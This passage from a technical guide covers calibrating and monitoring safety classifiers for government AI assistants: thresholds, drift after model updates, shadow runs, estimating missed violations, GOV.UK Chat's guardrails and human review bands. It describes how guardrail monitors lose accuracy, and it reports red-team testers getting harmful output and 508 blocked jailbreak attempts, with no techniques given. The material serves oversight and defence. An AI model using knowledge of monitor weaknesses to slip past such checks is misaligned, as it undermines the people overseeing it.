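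GovTech also runs Sentinel, a service that gives government developers access to LionGuard and other filters through one interface, with adjustable confidence thresholds. This arrangement is sensible because one specialist team maintains the classifiers while each agency fits the thresholds to its own users. But adjustable thresholds are only useful to an agency that has local data to set them with. Sentinel is in closed beta for Singapore's public officers and government applications, and GovTech lists the service's benchmarking report as forthcoming.

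### Different policy and costs

A change in how serious each kind of error is is the easiest to handle. If a housing office decides that a wrongly withheld answer is as bad as a miss, rather than a ninth as bad, the threshold on calibrated probabilities moves from 0.1 to 0.5. The office doesn't have to label new examples, because the probabilities are still calibrated.

When a label means something different in a new deployment, the classifier's probabilities are wrong there. A tax office asks people for their identification number, so a message that contains one is routine. A school that runs a homework assistant may want to flag the same message as an exposure of private data. The text and its score are identical in both services and only the correct label differs, so the difference cannot be detected from unlabelled traffic.

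*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the effects of a change in the mix of requests and a change in the correct outcomes on a system that answers only the requests it is sure about. Coverage is the share of cases the system settles by itself. When the share of requests outside its remit rose to 30%, its precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but coverage fell to 0.455. Reweighting couldn't correct for a change in the correct outcomes alone, because the inputs stayed the same. At a 5% shift in outcomes, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system settled no cases.

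If the classifier reads the policy as part of its input, rewording the policy can change the scores even when the meaning stays the same. Weng and colleagues gave their models 15 versions of the same instructions. The standard deviation of the scores for a given image and text was 0.16 to 0.30 on average, enough to move many cases across a threshold. They also cite Hu's finding that paraphrasing the policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

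UNESCO's classifier takes the names of its labels as input along with the text, so it could have a milder form of the same weakness. An agency that translates the label "discrimination" into its own language, or renames a label to match a statute, should treat the change as a new deployment and test the threshold again.

### A changed model version

Software updates can change scores without anyone at the public body making a decision. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated one while keeping the probe, threshold and prompts the same.

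The study made 18 such comparisons, using 16 public updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The two groups differed both in the kind of update and in how the models read the prompts, so the results don't show which kind of update is safer.

In the worst case, the rate of false flags rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An increase by the same factor in the running example would mean about 2,400 false flags a day instead of 160. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons. The updates had shifted the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together, which keeps their order the same but pushes many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold.

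The usual AUROC check after an update is therefore nearly useless for detecting changes in the false-positive rate. In a wider set of tests on the first group of updates, a rule based on AUROC detected 1.9% of the cases in which that rate had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim instead use the new model to score a stored set of harmless prompts, then estimate the false-positive rate from the average and spread of the scores. Their method detected 91.8% of these cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. Resetting the threshold on stored or fresh harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels.

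The result applies most directly to filters that work in this way, such as PGuard. A separate classifier such as UNESCO's doesn't change when the assistant's language model does, although the draft answers it checks may. LionGuard 2 relies on an OpenAI model to convert each text into a list of numbers, and Tan and colleagues warn that any update to that model may require retraining and new benchmarks. Retraining takes them less than two minutes, so testing the new version is likely to be more work. When they trained the same classifier on the output of each of six such models, its F1 score in Singlish ranged from 44.6% to 88.1%.

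Keeping the version fixed avoids some of these surprises, and a public body should record the version next to each threshold. But a fixed version can't eliminate all variation in a hosted service. Iqbal and colleagues sent the same 500 texts per dataset to the same version of Jev four times. Its top answer was the same in at least 96.4% of cases, but individual probabilities differed by up to 0.29 between runs. A citizen's message that scores near the threshold could therefore be flagged one day but not the next, even if neither the message nor the version changes.

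To reset a threshold after an update, the body needs a stored set of harmless messages, but real messages may contain personal data. Messages written by staff would avoid the privacy problem, but they could reproduce the error Tehabsim and colleagues found with curated prompts. Real messages with names and numbers replaced are probably the best compromise, as long as the replacements don't noticeably change the scores.

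## Testing on live traffic before flags take effect, and after

A service's own messages are the best evidence for setting its thresholds, but they only exist once people use the assistant. A shadow run collects this evidence before flags take effect. For a few weeks, the classifier scores live traffic and the software records the flags without changing anything for users. Most of the other checks before launch either prepare for the shadow run or use its results.

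### From label definitions to release

The labels should be defined first, because changing a definition later makes the labelling done under the old one worthless. Policy staff decide what the service should look for, and lawyers check whether the service may record it and act on it. People who depend on the service should try the definitions on messages they might send themselves. They are the most likely to notice that "absence of human oversight" would flag a complaint about an automated decision. Each label needs a written definition, examples of messages that do and don't fit it, and a list of the actions a flag may trigger, and the service doesn't need a label if nobody can name an action for it.

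The shadow run should last long enough to cover the service's normal cycle, including payment days and filing deadlines. In the running example, four weeks produce 6,720 flags, of which about 2,240 are correct, or some 190 per label if violations are spread evenly. Any filter that already protects users stays on during the run. A new assistant has no live traffic, so its shadow run has to be a closed pilot, whose volunteers may write differently from the general public. The team also has to decide in advance what a labeller should do on reading that somebody is in immediate danger, since this is the only case where doing nothing would be wrong.

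The people who label the texts must not see the scores, since anyone who knows that a message scored 0.95 will tend to look for the violation in it. Flagged and unflagged texts should arrive in one queue, in random order, because a batch of only flagged texts reveals the classifier's decision.

Labelling mistakes distort the results most among unflagged texts. Suppose labellers wrongly see a violation in one harmless text per thousand. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged messages would then contain about two false violations. Each sampled message stands for about 50 messages, so the team would report about 100 misses that don't exist, five times the real number. A second person should therefore read every text in which the first found a violation, mixed with other texts so that the second reader can't guess why it was included.

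Next, the team fits the calibration curves and thresholds on one part of the labelled texts and measures the errors on another. Splitting by date is better than splitting at random, for example by fitting on the first three weeks and testing on the fourth. With a random split, a claimant who sends the same complaint six times could appear in both parts and make the results look too good. For the same reason, the test should leave out users whose earlier messages were used for fitting. If the team changes a threshold after seeing the test results, it needs new texts to test again.

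The team should also break the results down by language and user group. Suppose 5% of the example's messages come from people writing in a second language, and the classifier flags 1% of their harmless messages. That makes 50 false flags a day. Everyone else gets 110, a rate of 0.12%. The overall rate is still 0.16%, but the people writing in a second language receive almost a third of the false flags. The team can usually tell a message's language from its text, but not the user's disability or ethnicity, and asking every user about these to test a filter would be intrusive. Volunteers from those groups can supply test messages instead.

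The acceptance criteria should be in writing before anyone sees the results, because a team with a launch date will find most results acceptable. A service that only sends flagged cases to a reviewer might use these:

| Criterion | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| False flags, all users | At most 0.2% of harmless messages, at 95% confidence |
| False flags, each language | At most 0.4% of harmless messages, at 95% confidence |
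| Calibration | Of the messages scored 0.3 to 0.4, between 25% and 45% carry the label |
| Known violations | The classifier flags at least 150 of 200 test messages written for the purpose |
| Workload | At most 320 flags on the busiest day, enough for four officials |

The limits on false flags are easy to check because this requires reading only the flagged texts. One day's 240 flags include 160 false ones, which puts the false-positive rate between about 0.14% and 0.19%, a much narrower range than UNESCO's test gave.

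A named person then signs off the results, or records in writing why the service is going ahead although it failed a criterion. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) compares four frameworks that British departments use for AI and finds that all four cover the review before launch thoroughly, but three give little guidance on the handover into live service. Chakraborty proposes recording normal traffic and error rates, and the values that should trigger an alarm, before the project team hands over to the operational staff. The proposal has not yet been evaluated, but without such a baseline nobody can tell later whether the classifier has got worse.

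The release should go in stages, starting with the mildest action and a small share of users. For example, flags might at first only create log entries in one office, then also feed the review queue there, and then do both in other offices. Each stage needs a way to undo it, and the most useful is a switch that stops flags from having any effect while the assistant keeps running. The service should also keep the previous model and thresholds, along with a list of the users whom flags have affected, so that it can reverse both a faulty release and its consequences.

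### Estimating what the classifier missed

Misses are much harder to count than false flags because they are scattered among the unflagged messages. Suppose the team reads all 240 flagged messages from one day and a random 2,000 of the 99,760 unflagged ones, and finds one violation in the sample. Each sampled message represents about 50 unflagged ones, so the team estimates about 50 misses, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 280. If 80 of the 240 flags were correct, recall could be anywhere from about 22% to 98%.

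The example has 20 actual misses, but the team can't get that estimate from a sample of this size. The sample contains no violations 67% of the time, one 27% of the time, and two or more 6% of the time, so the team would estimate 0, 50, or at least 100 misses, respectively.

One improvement is to read more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, where most misses probably are. In this hypothetical split of the day's unflagged messages, the 1,000 with the highest scores contain 18 of the 20 misses:

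| Unflagged messages | Total | Misses | Sample read | Messages each one stands for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 18 | 500 | 2 |
| All others | 98,760 | 2 | 1,500 | about 66 |

The team still reads 2,000 messages and weights each violation it finds by the number in the last column, as the mental-health pilot did with its segments. It would typically find nine violations in the upper group and none in the lower, which gives an estimate of 18 misses and a recall of 82%, close to the real 80%. The estimate's typical error (its standard deviation) falls from 31 misses to 12. The software has to store each message's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the weights afterwards.

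The worst-case estimate of recall hardly improves. The nine violations found among the 500 messages imply about 11 to 29 in the upper group. The team found none in the other 1,500, but there could still be up to about 240 misses among the remaining 98,760. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 23% to 88%, which rules out a nearly perfect classifier but not a very poor one.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 20 of those 98,760 messages are violations, the team would have to read about 13,000 of them and find no violations. At 80 cases a day, that would take one official more than 160 working days. Lowering the threshold is also least likely to catch the missed violations with low scores. These may be in a language the classifier handles poorly or use wording that its training texts didn't contain.

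A different model, such as a large language model given the label definitions, can find some of the violations that the classifier misses. It searches the unflagged messages and picks out a few hundred for staff to read. These messages become another group in the table, with their own weight. Violations that both models miss stay hidden. Staff and affected groups can also write test messages that contain known violations. Recall on these is easy to measure, but real offenders may word theirs differently. Even after doing all this, a public body should publish its recall as a range.

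### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the British government's assistant, has taken many of these steps with checks that produce no scores. Simple pattern matching first rejects any question containing a phone number, email address or card number, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the service's transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (then GDS's parent department). A language model then checks the question for a possible jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or fail, as *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes. Another model call checks the draft answer against a numbered list of rules, for example on personal data or political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any it breaks. GDS therefore has no threshold to adjust, though it can make a check stricter by rewording the model's instructions. It also can't use scores to pick out borderline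 cases for labelling.

GDS decided on the answer check in July 2024. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, had exposed problems that the team didn't expect to solve with better instructions to the main model. In its design record, *Output guardrails* (2024), the team compared a separate call for each rule, a single call for all of them, and a specially trained model. It chose the single call, which had tested well, cost less and could be ready for the pilot.

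The team also wrote that it wanted to monitor the false-positive rate in live use, because wrongly blocked answers would make the service less useful, but that it considered misses acceptable in a closed pilot. That was reasonable for a limited number of volunteers, but the judgement would need re-examining before being applied to the general public. GDS gave no false-positive rate for the guardrails in its later posts about the pilots and the launch.

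Before the first pilot, GDS disclosed in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that its own testers had got harmful or inappropriate output from the assistant, and that it had strengthened the guardrails as a result. It worked with two other government teams, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that content designers, red teams and legal advisers helped develop the guardrails, but doesn't mention claimants or other groups the rules might affect.

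GDS reported on both pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question–answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 questions within Chat's remit |

Across the two pilots, GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts and found that the guardrails had stopped them all. If those attempts were typical, no more than about 0.6% of such attempts would succeed, at 95% confidence. But GDS doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. The count would miss any that got past the checks unnoticed, so the result doesn't show that recall was 100%. DSIT notes that the AI Security Institute and a separate security review also found the system resilient but warned that some attempts might still succeed.

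Chat answered 88% of the questions within its remit by the end of the pilots. A guardrail may have wrongly blocked some of the other 12%, but GDS doesn't break the figure down.

According to the record for the app pilot, GDS completed a data-protection impact assessment and two security reviews in September 2025, a month before the test. The record lists the senior responsible owner as the Director of Products and Services but doesn't name the person in that post.

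GDS opened Chat to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and watched how they used it. More than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month and that users have to opt in to Chat. The guardrails were already blocking questions and answers during the unannounced period, so it was a staged release rather than a shadow run.

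*Turning GOV.UK Chat off*, a guide for GDS staff, explains how an administrator with the right permissions can shut down the app's connection to Chat or the web version separately. The administrator must record a written reason for the audit trail. The guide covers only these two switches, and using either one stops the answers as well as the guardrails.

Since the launch, automated monitoring has flagged possible safety and quality problems for human review. GDS keeps the code for finding unintended responses, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, in a private repository. Outsiders can't tell how many conversations staff read, or whether these include a random sample of unflagged ones.

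GDS still called Chat experimental in August 2026 (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). It had planned to start testing on the GOV.UK website later in the year, but it told readers under the launch post that Chat was available only in the app and that it would explore the web in future. Responsibility for the service has also moved. The government redistributed DSIT's functions among other departments in July 2026 (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026), and Computer Weekly reported that GDS went to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. The October 2025 privacy notice still names DSIT as the body responsible for users' data.

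GDS's terms, privacy notice and transparency record don't state how repeated flags affect a user's access. The app's general terms, GDS's *GOV.UK app*, allow GDS to end a user's right to use the app if they breach the terms, with or without a chance to put things right, and to remove the app remotely from their devices. The assistant's terms, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), also forbid users to enter personal data, but don't specify whether someone who keeps typing in a phone number could lose access. GDS uses "limited data" to investigate malicious use, according to the privacy notice, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, and its staff have an administrative system that highlights such use. GDS has not published how many flags lead to a restriction, how long a restriction lasts or any rule that a person must decide.

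### Why flagged cases and appeals mislead

Once flags take effect, officials who review flagged messages and users who appeal give a service a steady supply of labels. These labels include none of the messages the classifier should have flagged but didn't, so they are not enough on their own for updating its calibration and thresholds.

Suppose people start to use new wording and the example classifier's recall halves. The officials see correct flags drop from 80 to 40 a day and may well conclude that violations have halved, although there are still 100 a day. If they raise the threshold because a larger share of the flags is now wrong, they will miss even more violations.

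A calibration curve fitted only on flagged cases has no data below the threshold. The team can use the labels from those cases to justify raising the threshold, but never lowering it. With regular updates based on these labels, the classifier could gradually stop detecting whole kinds of violation while its precision appears to improve.

Appeals are even less representative. Nobody appeals because the classifier missed something, and few people appeal against a flag they can't see. If 5% of the 160 wrongly flagged users appeal and all of them win, the service overturns eight of the day's 240 flags. The real share of wrong flags is 67%, but the share overturned on appeal is only 3%. People who appeal are also likely to be more confident writers, so thresholds adjusted to their cases may not help others. Each successful appeal still corrects an error for that user and provides an example of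 what went wrong.

The remedy is for the software to keep drawing a random sample from all messages, whatever their scores. In the example, it might draw 100 messages a day, slightly more than one official can read. As in the shadow run, labellers must not see the scores. Within a month the sample contains about 3,000 messages, nearly all harmless, which is roughly the minimum for setting a threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate of 0.1%. A sample of only unflagged messages would not work for this, because it would leave out the highest-scoring harmless messages.

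Misses turn up slowly in the sample. In a year it would contain about seven, each representing 1,000 messages. Combined with the 29,200 correct flags, seven misses would put recall somewhere between 67% and 91%. The sample would reveal that recall had halved, but perhaps only after many months. The service can detect such a drop sooner by also reading some messages just below the threshold every day and weighting them as before.

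### Watching for drift

Scores are available immediately for every message, so they can give an earlier warning than labels. The service compares each week's distribution of scores with the shadow run's, separately for each label and language. It should track the number of flags and the number of messages just below the threshold.

If messages were independent and flags averaged 240 a day, the daily count would fall between about 210 and 270 on 19 days out of 20. Real traffic varies more because one letter from the office can prompt hundreds of similar questions. The alarm limits should therefore be based on the variation during the shadow run.

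General measures of drift can easily overlook a change in the flags. Credit-scoring teams often use the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each score range before (*p*) and after (*q*):

index = sum over all ranges of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

Many teams treat an index of 0.1 as the first warning. If the share of flagged messages doubled from 0.24% to 0.48% and nothing else changed, the index for two ranges, flagged and unflagged, would be about 0.0017, too low to trigger that warning.

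An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so someone has to read a sample to find it. A new law that makes a previously permitted practice discriminatory doesn't set off an alarm, because the scores stay the same.

### Testing again after a change

The test needs to be repeated when there is a new version of the classifier, a new label definition or a change to the assistant. A change to the assistant matters because the classifier may score its drafts differently, and new functions can make a wrong flag more harmful.

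GDS is considering two such changes to GOV.UK Chat. It would like to show users the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, because answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The current check needs the complete answer, so GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails. GDS is also exploring whether Chat could complete tasks for users (Cummings, 2026, *GOV.UK app*). If it did, a false alarm would interrupt an application instead of withholding a summary of guidance.

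British regulators take a similar position on personal AI agents. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 letter, the regulators told firms to check both the original product and later changes to it against the legal requirements. The letter concerns companies, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a public service whose users can't leave.

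Not every change needs another full shadow run. The first step is to run stored examples through the new version. GDS's tool for this, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, tests one component at a time by comparing its output with the expected output. GDS also requires each change to improve at least one of six qualities, such as accuracy or safety, without making any of the others worse. But stored examples can only reveal the kinds of problems that somebody has already collected.

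The team next runs the new version in shadow beside the old one. Suppose the old version flags 240 messages in a day, the new one flags 260, and both flag 200 of the same messages. Staff only have to read the 40 messages that only the old version flagged and the 60 that only the new one flagged. If they find 10 violations in the first group and 16 in the second, the new version catches six more violations a day and raises 14 more false alarms. The team can judge whether the extra violations caught justify the extra false alarms without knowing how many violations both versions miss. A comparison over several weeks will show whether the difference is more than chance.

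If a label's definition has changed, the team has to label texts again. In every case, it should record the new version, its thresholds, the test results and who approved them. It should then take a new baseline for the drift checks.

### Limits on reading citizens' conversations

All these estimates depend on officials reading messages that people wrote to get help. In the example, officials read three flagged messages for every violation they find, and about 5,000 for every violation they find in the random sample of unflagged messages. A larger sample gives a better estimate of recall, but it exposes thousands of innocent people's questions about their health, debts or immigration status.

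GDS relies on users' consent to process their conversations, and one of the three screens that introduce Chat explains how GDS uses them. The stated purposes include improving the service and investigating malicious use. If people who distrust the government decline to use Chat, the sample will exclude their messages and the error rates will cover only people who use it. The privacy notice gives a separate legal ground for sensitive personal data on GOV.UK's own pages, but none for health details that a user types into a question.

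According to the October 2025 record, GDS stores questions and answers for 12 months, and only authorised members of its AI team can read them. Clearing the history on a phone doesn't delete the server copies. After the launch, the consumer organisation Which? reported in *Government launches AI chatbot* that users could see their history for 90 days, while GDS kept the logs for 12 months. The government told Which? that it stores this data separately from people's login identities.

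A public body can limit the intrusion further by masking names, addresses and reference numbers before a labeller sees the text, and by showing only as much of the conversation as the label requires. Flags from a shadow run should stay out of users' case files, where an official might later act on them.

Deletion also limits later tests, because the service can keep its error rates and score distributions but can't run a new classifier version on messages it no longer has. With a 12-month limit, the service has to replenish the stored test set from the standing sample, and the set will keep losing rare violations. The body could keep some of these violations longer by rewriting the messages so that nobody can identify the sender.

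## Deciding which cases a person reviews

An official can rarely rule on a flag before the system withholds an answer, because a three-minute review would make a GOV.UK Chat user wait about 18 times as long as usual. The official does have time to rule before the office warns users about their conduct, reports them to another authority or restricts their access, because none of these has to happen while the user waits.

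### Before or after the action

The more severe an action is and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the case for having a person decide first. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies this principle to federal decisions through four impact levels, ranging from effects that are usually brief and reversible to those that are irreversible and perpetual. In the 2023 text, decisions at the lower levels need no direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the higher levels. Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that sets the level, still takes duration and reversibility into account, and the required human involvement still rises with the level.

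For an assistant, the order might look like this:

| Action | If the flag was wrong | When a person rules |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Staff can delete it | Afterwards, on a sample |
| Warning beside an answer | The user still has the answer | Afterwards |
| Withheld answer | The user may miss a deadline | Afterwards, within hours |
| Warning about the user's conduct | The office can apologise, but the user may stop asking for help | Before |
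| Restricted access | The office can restore access, but perhaps not a lost benefit | Before |
| Report to another authority | The office can't take it back | Before |

If somebody's life may be in danger, the case goes to the front of the queue, but an official still decides whether to call the emergency services. A short automatic pause may be defensible while someone is attacking the service, as long as it ends by itself unless an official confirms it.

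If a service lets its classifier withhold answers by itself, which UNESCO's may not do, it could add a second automatic check for uncertain cases. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested this on 970 requests. The system answered requests that scored below 0.30 and refused those above 0.90. For the 79 in between, it also checked the draft answer. This reduced the number of harmful requests answered from 47 to 40 out of 720, but raised the number of safe requests refused from 4 to 10 out of 250. The same increase among the running example's harmless messages would mean about 2,400 more wrong refusals a day. Ordinary questions may be wrongly refused less often than test prompts, but the second check doesn't replace a person, so users who get a refusal need a quick way to reach one.

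### The review band

A review band has two thresholds. The system does nothing if a score is below the lower threshold and acts if it is above the upper one. An official decides the cases in between.

The costs determine where the thresholds go. As before, c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of a miss. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN, and acting automatically has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP. The third option is to ask an official. If officials always decide correctly, the only cost is that of the review, c_R, which includes the official's time and the intrusion on the user's privacy.

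A review is worthwhile when it costs no more than either alternative, so the band is:

c_R / c_FN ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − c_R / c_FP

If reviews are so expensive that the lower edge of the review band would be above the upper edge, there is no band, and the single threshold from the two-cost rule applies.

Suppose, as in the example, that a wrongful restriction is fifty times as bad as a miss, and that a review is a tenth as bad as a miss. The review band then runs from 0.1 to 0.998. Each of the 240 daily flags has a probability of about 0.33, so officials should read them all. Those reviews are together as bad as 24 misses and can prevent 80, if a restriction would avert the harm. With the single threshold of 0.98 and no reviewers, the service would restrict nobody and prevent none of the 80 misses.

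By the arithmetic in this example, restrictions above 0.998 could still be automatic. Where the law or the classifier's conditions require a human decision, the upper edge of the review band moves to 1 and officials read even the most certain cases. Reviewers also make mistakes, which makes review less useful and narrows the band.

### Choosing the band under a review budget

When staff can't read every case in the band, they should read those where a review prevents the most harm. The value of a review is the expected harm from the mistake the system would otherwise make, which is the smaller of *p* × c_FN and (1 − *p*) × c_FP.

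Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, consider the case where both errors are equally harmful. The value of a review is then the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is highest at 0.5, so reviewers should start with the cases closest to 0.5. If one error is more harmful than the other, the best starting point changes. For restrictions in the example, the value of a review rises until *p* reaches 0.98, so overstretched officials should read the most likely violations first.

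Muric and Minton tried 900 pairs of thresholds on simulated sets of 10,000 cases to find the best pair for a given budget. In the main simulation, half the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1. The best F1 was about 0.93 with 20% of cases under review, and further reviews improved it less and less. In the example, 20% of traffic would be 20,000 messages a day, which would take 1,000 hours to read at three minutes each. The pattern of diminishing gains is therefore more useful to a public body than the 20% figure.

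They also applied the method to a real system that matches database records, where F1 exceeded 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases under review. They had no correct answers to check these records against, so they calculated F1 from the system's own scores, assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes. If either assumption fails, the real F1 could be much lower.

The framework's stated objective is also flawed because it counts the violations that the system or its reviewers find but ignores false alarms. Flagging every message and reviewing none would therefore maximise it. The F1 results don't have this problem, because false alarms lower F1. A public body would do better to minimise the total of false alarms, misses and reviews, weighted by how much each matters.

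### How well uncertainty identifies errors

A review band helps only if the classifier's errors are mostly among its uncertain cases. A risk–coverage curve shows whether they are. Coverage is the share of cases the system settles by itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the system settles cases in order from most to least certain. If certainty were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat, and reviewing the least certain cases would be no better than reviewing cases at random.

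Hu measured this for the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag. The last column, calculated from the error rates, is the share of each model's errors that reviewers would see if they read the half of the cases it was least certain about. A random half would contain 50% of the errors.

| Model | Error rate, no review | Least certain 20% reviewed | Least certain 50% reviewed | Errors in the reviewed half |
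|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 64% |

Sending some cases to human review halved Gemma's error rate on the rest, but OLMo still got almost a quarter of its remaining cases wrong. OLMo was the best calibrated of the five ranked models, so a buyer should ask for the risk–coverage curve as well as the calibration error.

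The measure of certainty also matters. For all six models, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer identified errors better than the confidence figure it wrote in its reply. Agreement among five repeated answers identified errors no better than the written figure for five of the models, and about as well for OLMo.

A filter built for the task can do better. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the label-only filter had an error rate of 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on those left after the least certain half were referred. The rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% for text and from 20.1% to 8.4% for images. The filter was less certain about images, where it made more mistakes.

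About half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful, but selective risk is harder to interpret when violations are rare. In the running example, sending all 240 flags to officials leaves 20 errors among the other 99,760 messages. The selective risk is only 0.02%, even though the service misses a fifth of the violations. A public body should therefore report the number of violations missed and harmless users affected alongside the selective risk.

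### What calibration can and can't change

Temperature scaling doesn't change Hu's error rates. Dividing every logit by the same number keeps the cases in the same order of certainty, so reviewers who read the least certain half get the same cases.

An intercept can change which cases officials review. In the earlier example of Platt scaling, the 900 labelled texts had logits of −3, −1, 1 or 3. Before the correction, the 300 texts with logits of −1 and 1 look least certain. If officials read those, 55 errors remain among the other 600 texts, and 50 of these are false alarms with a score of 0.95. Platt scaling lowers the score for a logit of 3 from 0.95 to 0.51 and the score for a logit of 1 to 0.19, so the 200 texts with those logits become the least certain. If officials read these instead, only 15 errors remain among the other 700. They read a third fewer texts and miss far fewer errors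 because their review now includes the classifier's most confident flags, which were its least reliable.

### Learning when to escalate

A service can also train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for language models that moderate content. The second model is a simple linear one that takes three kinds of input:

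- The probabilities of the possible answers, including the gap between the top two.
- The confidence figure that the language model wrote in its reply.
- Whether the language model answered "inconclusive", either because evidence was missing or because the policy didn't cover the case.

The distinction between the two "inconclusive" answers would be useful for ethics labels. A case with missing evidence can go to an experienced official with access to the file, and a case that the policy doesn't cover can go to the people who write the label definitions.

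The second model learns from decisions whose correctness is known, about 3,500 of them for the main dataset. The system accepts the language model's decision if its estimated chance of being right is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. Bachar and colleagues set the threshold to minimise the weighted total of reviews and undetected errors on held-out training data, counting a review as 0.64 of an undetected error. They tested the system on 1,680 English texts from OpenAI, each with several labels, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages.

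The reported cost fell most for GPT-4o-mini on the English texts, from $132 with the best simple confidence measure to $38. However, the cost formula counts part of the saving twice, because it excludes errors that reviewers catch from the cost of undetected errors and then subtracts the cost of those errors again.

The published F1 scores and escalation counts make it possible to recalculate the result. They imply the following for about 900 test decisions, 150 of which were wrong:

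| | Decisions reviewed | Errors caught | Cost, if an undetected error costs 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Simple confidence | 331 | 117 | 245 |
| Learned escalation | 148 | 105 | 140 |

Learned escalation needed fewer than half as many reviews as simple confidence and caught almost as many errors. But it cost only 7% less than no review, because reviews were so expensive. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the same decisions would cost 60 with learned escalation, 66 with simple confidence and 150 with no review. A public body that takes missed violations seriously would therefore gain far more from reviewing cases than from adding the second model.

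The gains also depended on the language model. On the videos, learned escalation cut GPT-4o-mini's reported cost from $37 to $22 but saved nothing for Llama or either Qwen model. A public body would have to test the method on its own classifier, and may not have thousands of labelled decisions to train the method.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) also trains a model to predict whether a filter's decision is correct. For Qwen3Guard, about 36% of decisions could stand without review if the service tolerated errors in 10% of them, and 60% could if it tolerated errors in 20%. At the 10% level, people would have to review nearly two thirds of decisions, which is far too many for a busy service.

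### A target that didn't hold on new cases

A threshold that meets an error target on labelled data can miss it on new cases. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) studied a small open model that answers predefined questions about customer service, invoices, security incidents and records of AI agents' work. The aim was to accept the model's confident answers, with at most 10% errors among them, and send the rest to a stronger judge. Nandakishore fixed the analysis plan in advance, which makes the failure to meet this target informative.

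On the 1,000 decisions used for fitting, a confidence threshold of 0.70 met the target, with an error rate of 9.2%. On 1,000 new decisions, the model settled 67% by itself and got 14.0% of those wrong. In a replication with a retrained model, the error rate rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. The confidence scores did help. In the first test, accepting the same number of answers at random would have raised the error rate by about 6.5 percentage points.

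The main cause was that the calibration curve and the threshold came from the same data. The plan used isotonic regression, which is flexible enough to fit noise in a small sample. The fitted curve gave low confidence to many of the errors in that data, so the threshold appeared to catch them, but the curve couldn't do the same for new errors.

Nandakishore suggests two remedies. The deployer can fit the calibration curve on one part of the labelled data and choose the threshold on another, or it can require the upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate, rather than the estimate itself, to meet the target. In an analysis done after the failure was known, the second remedy raised the threshold to 0.80. The error rate on the new decisions was then 10.1%, and the model settled 53% of them. In the same analysis, calibrating with a single temperature instead of isotonic regression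 gave an error rate of 10.0%, and the model settled 60% of the decisions.

Each case in the study came with five questions. When the system had to be confident about all five before settling a case, at a threshold of 0.80, it settled only 11 of 200 cases. A service that sends a message to an official whenever any of its twelve labels is uncertain could likewise end up reviewing far more messages than it expected.

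The correct answers in the study came from another language model, so an "error" is a disagreement with that model. This doesn't affect the lesson about fitting a threshold, but the error rates don't predict how often officials would disagree with Laya.

### When the queue overflows

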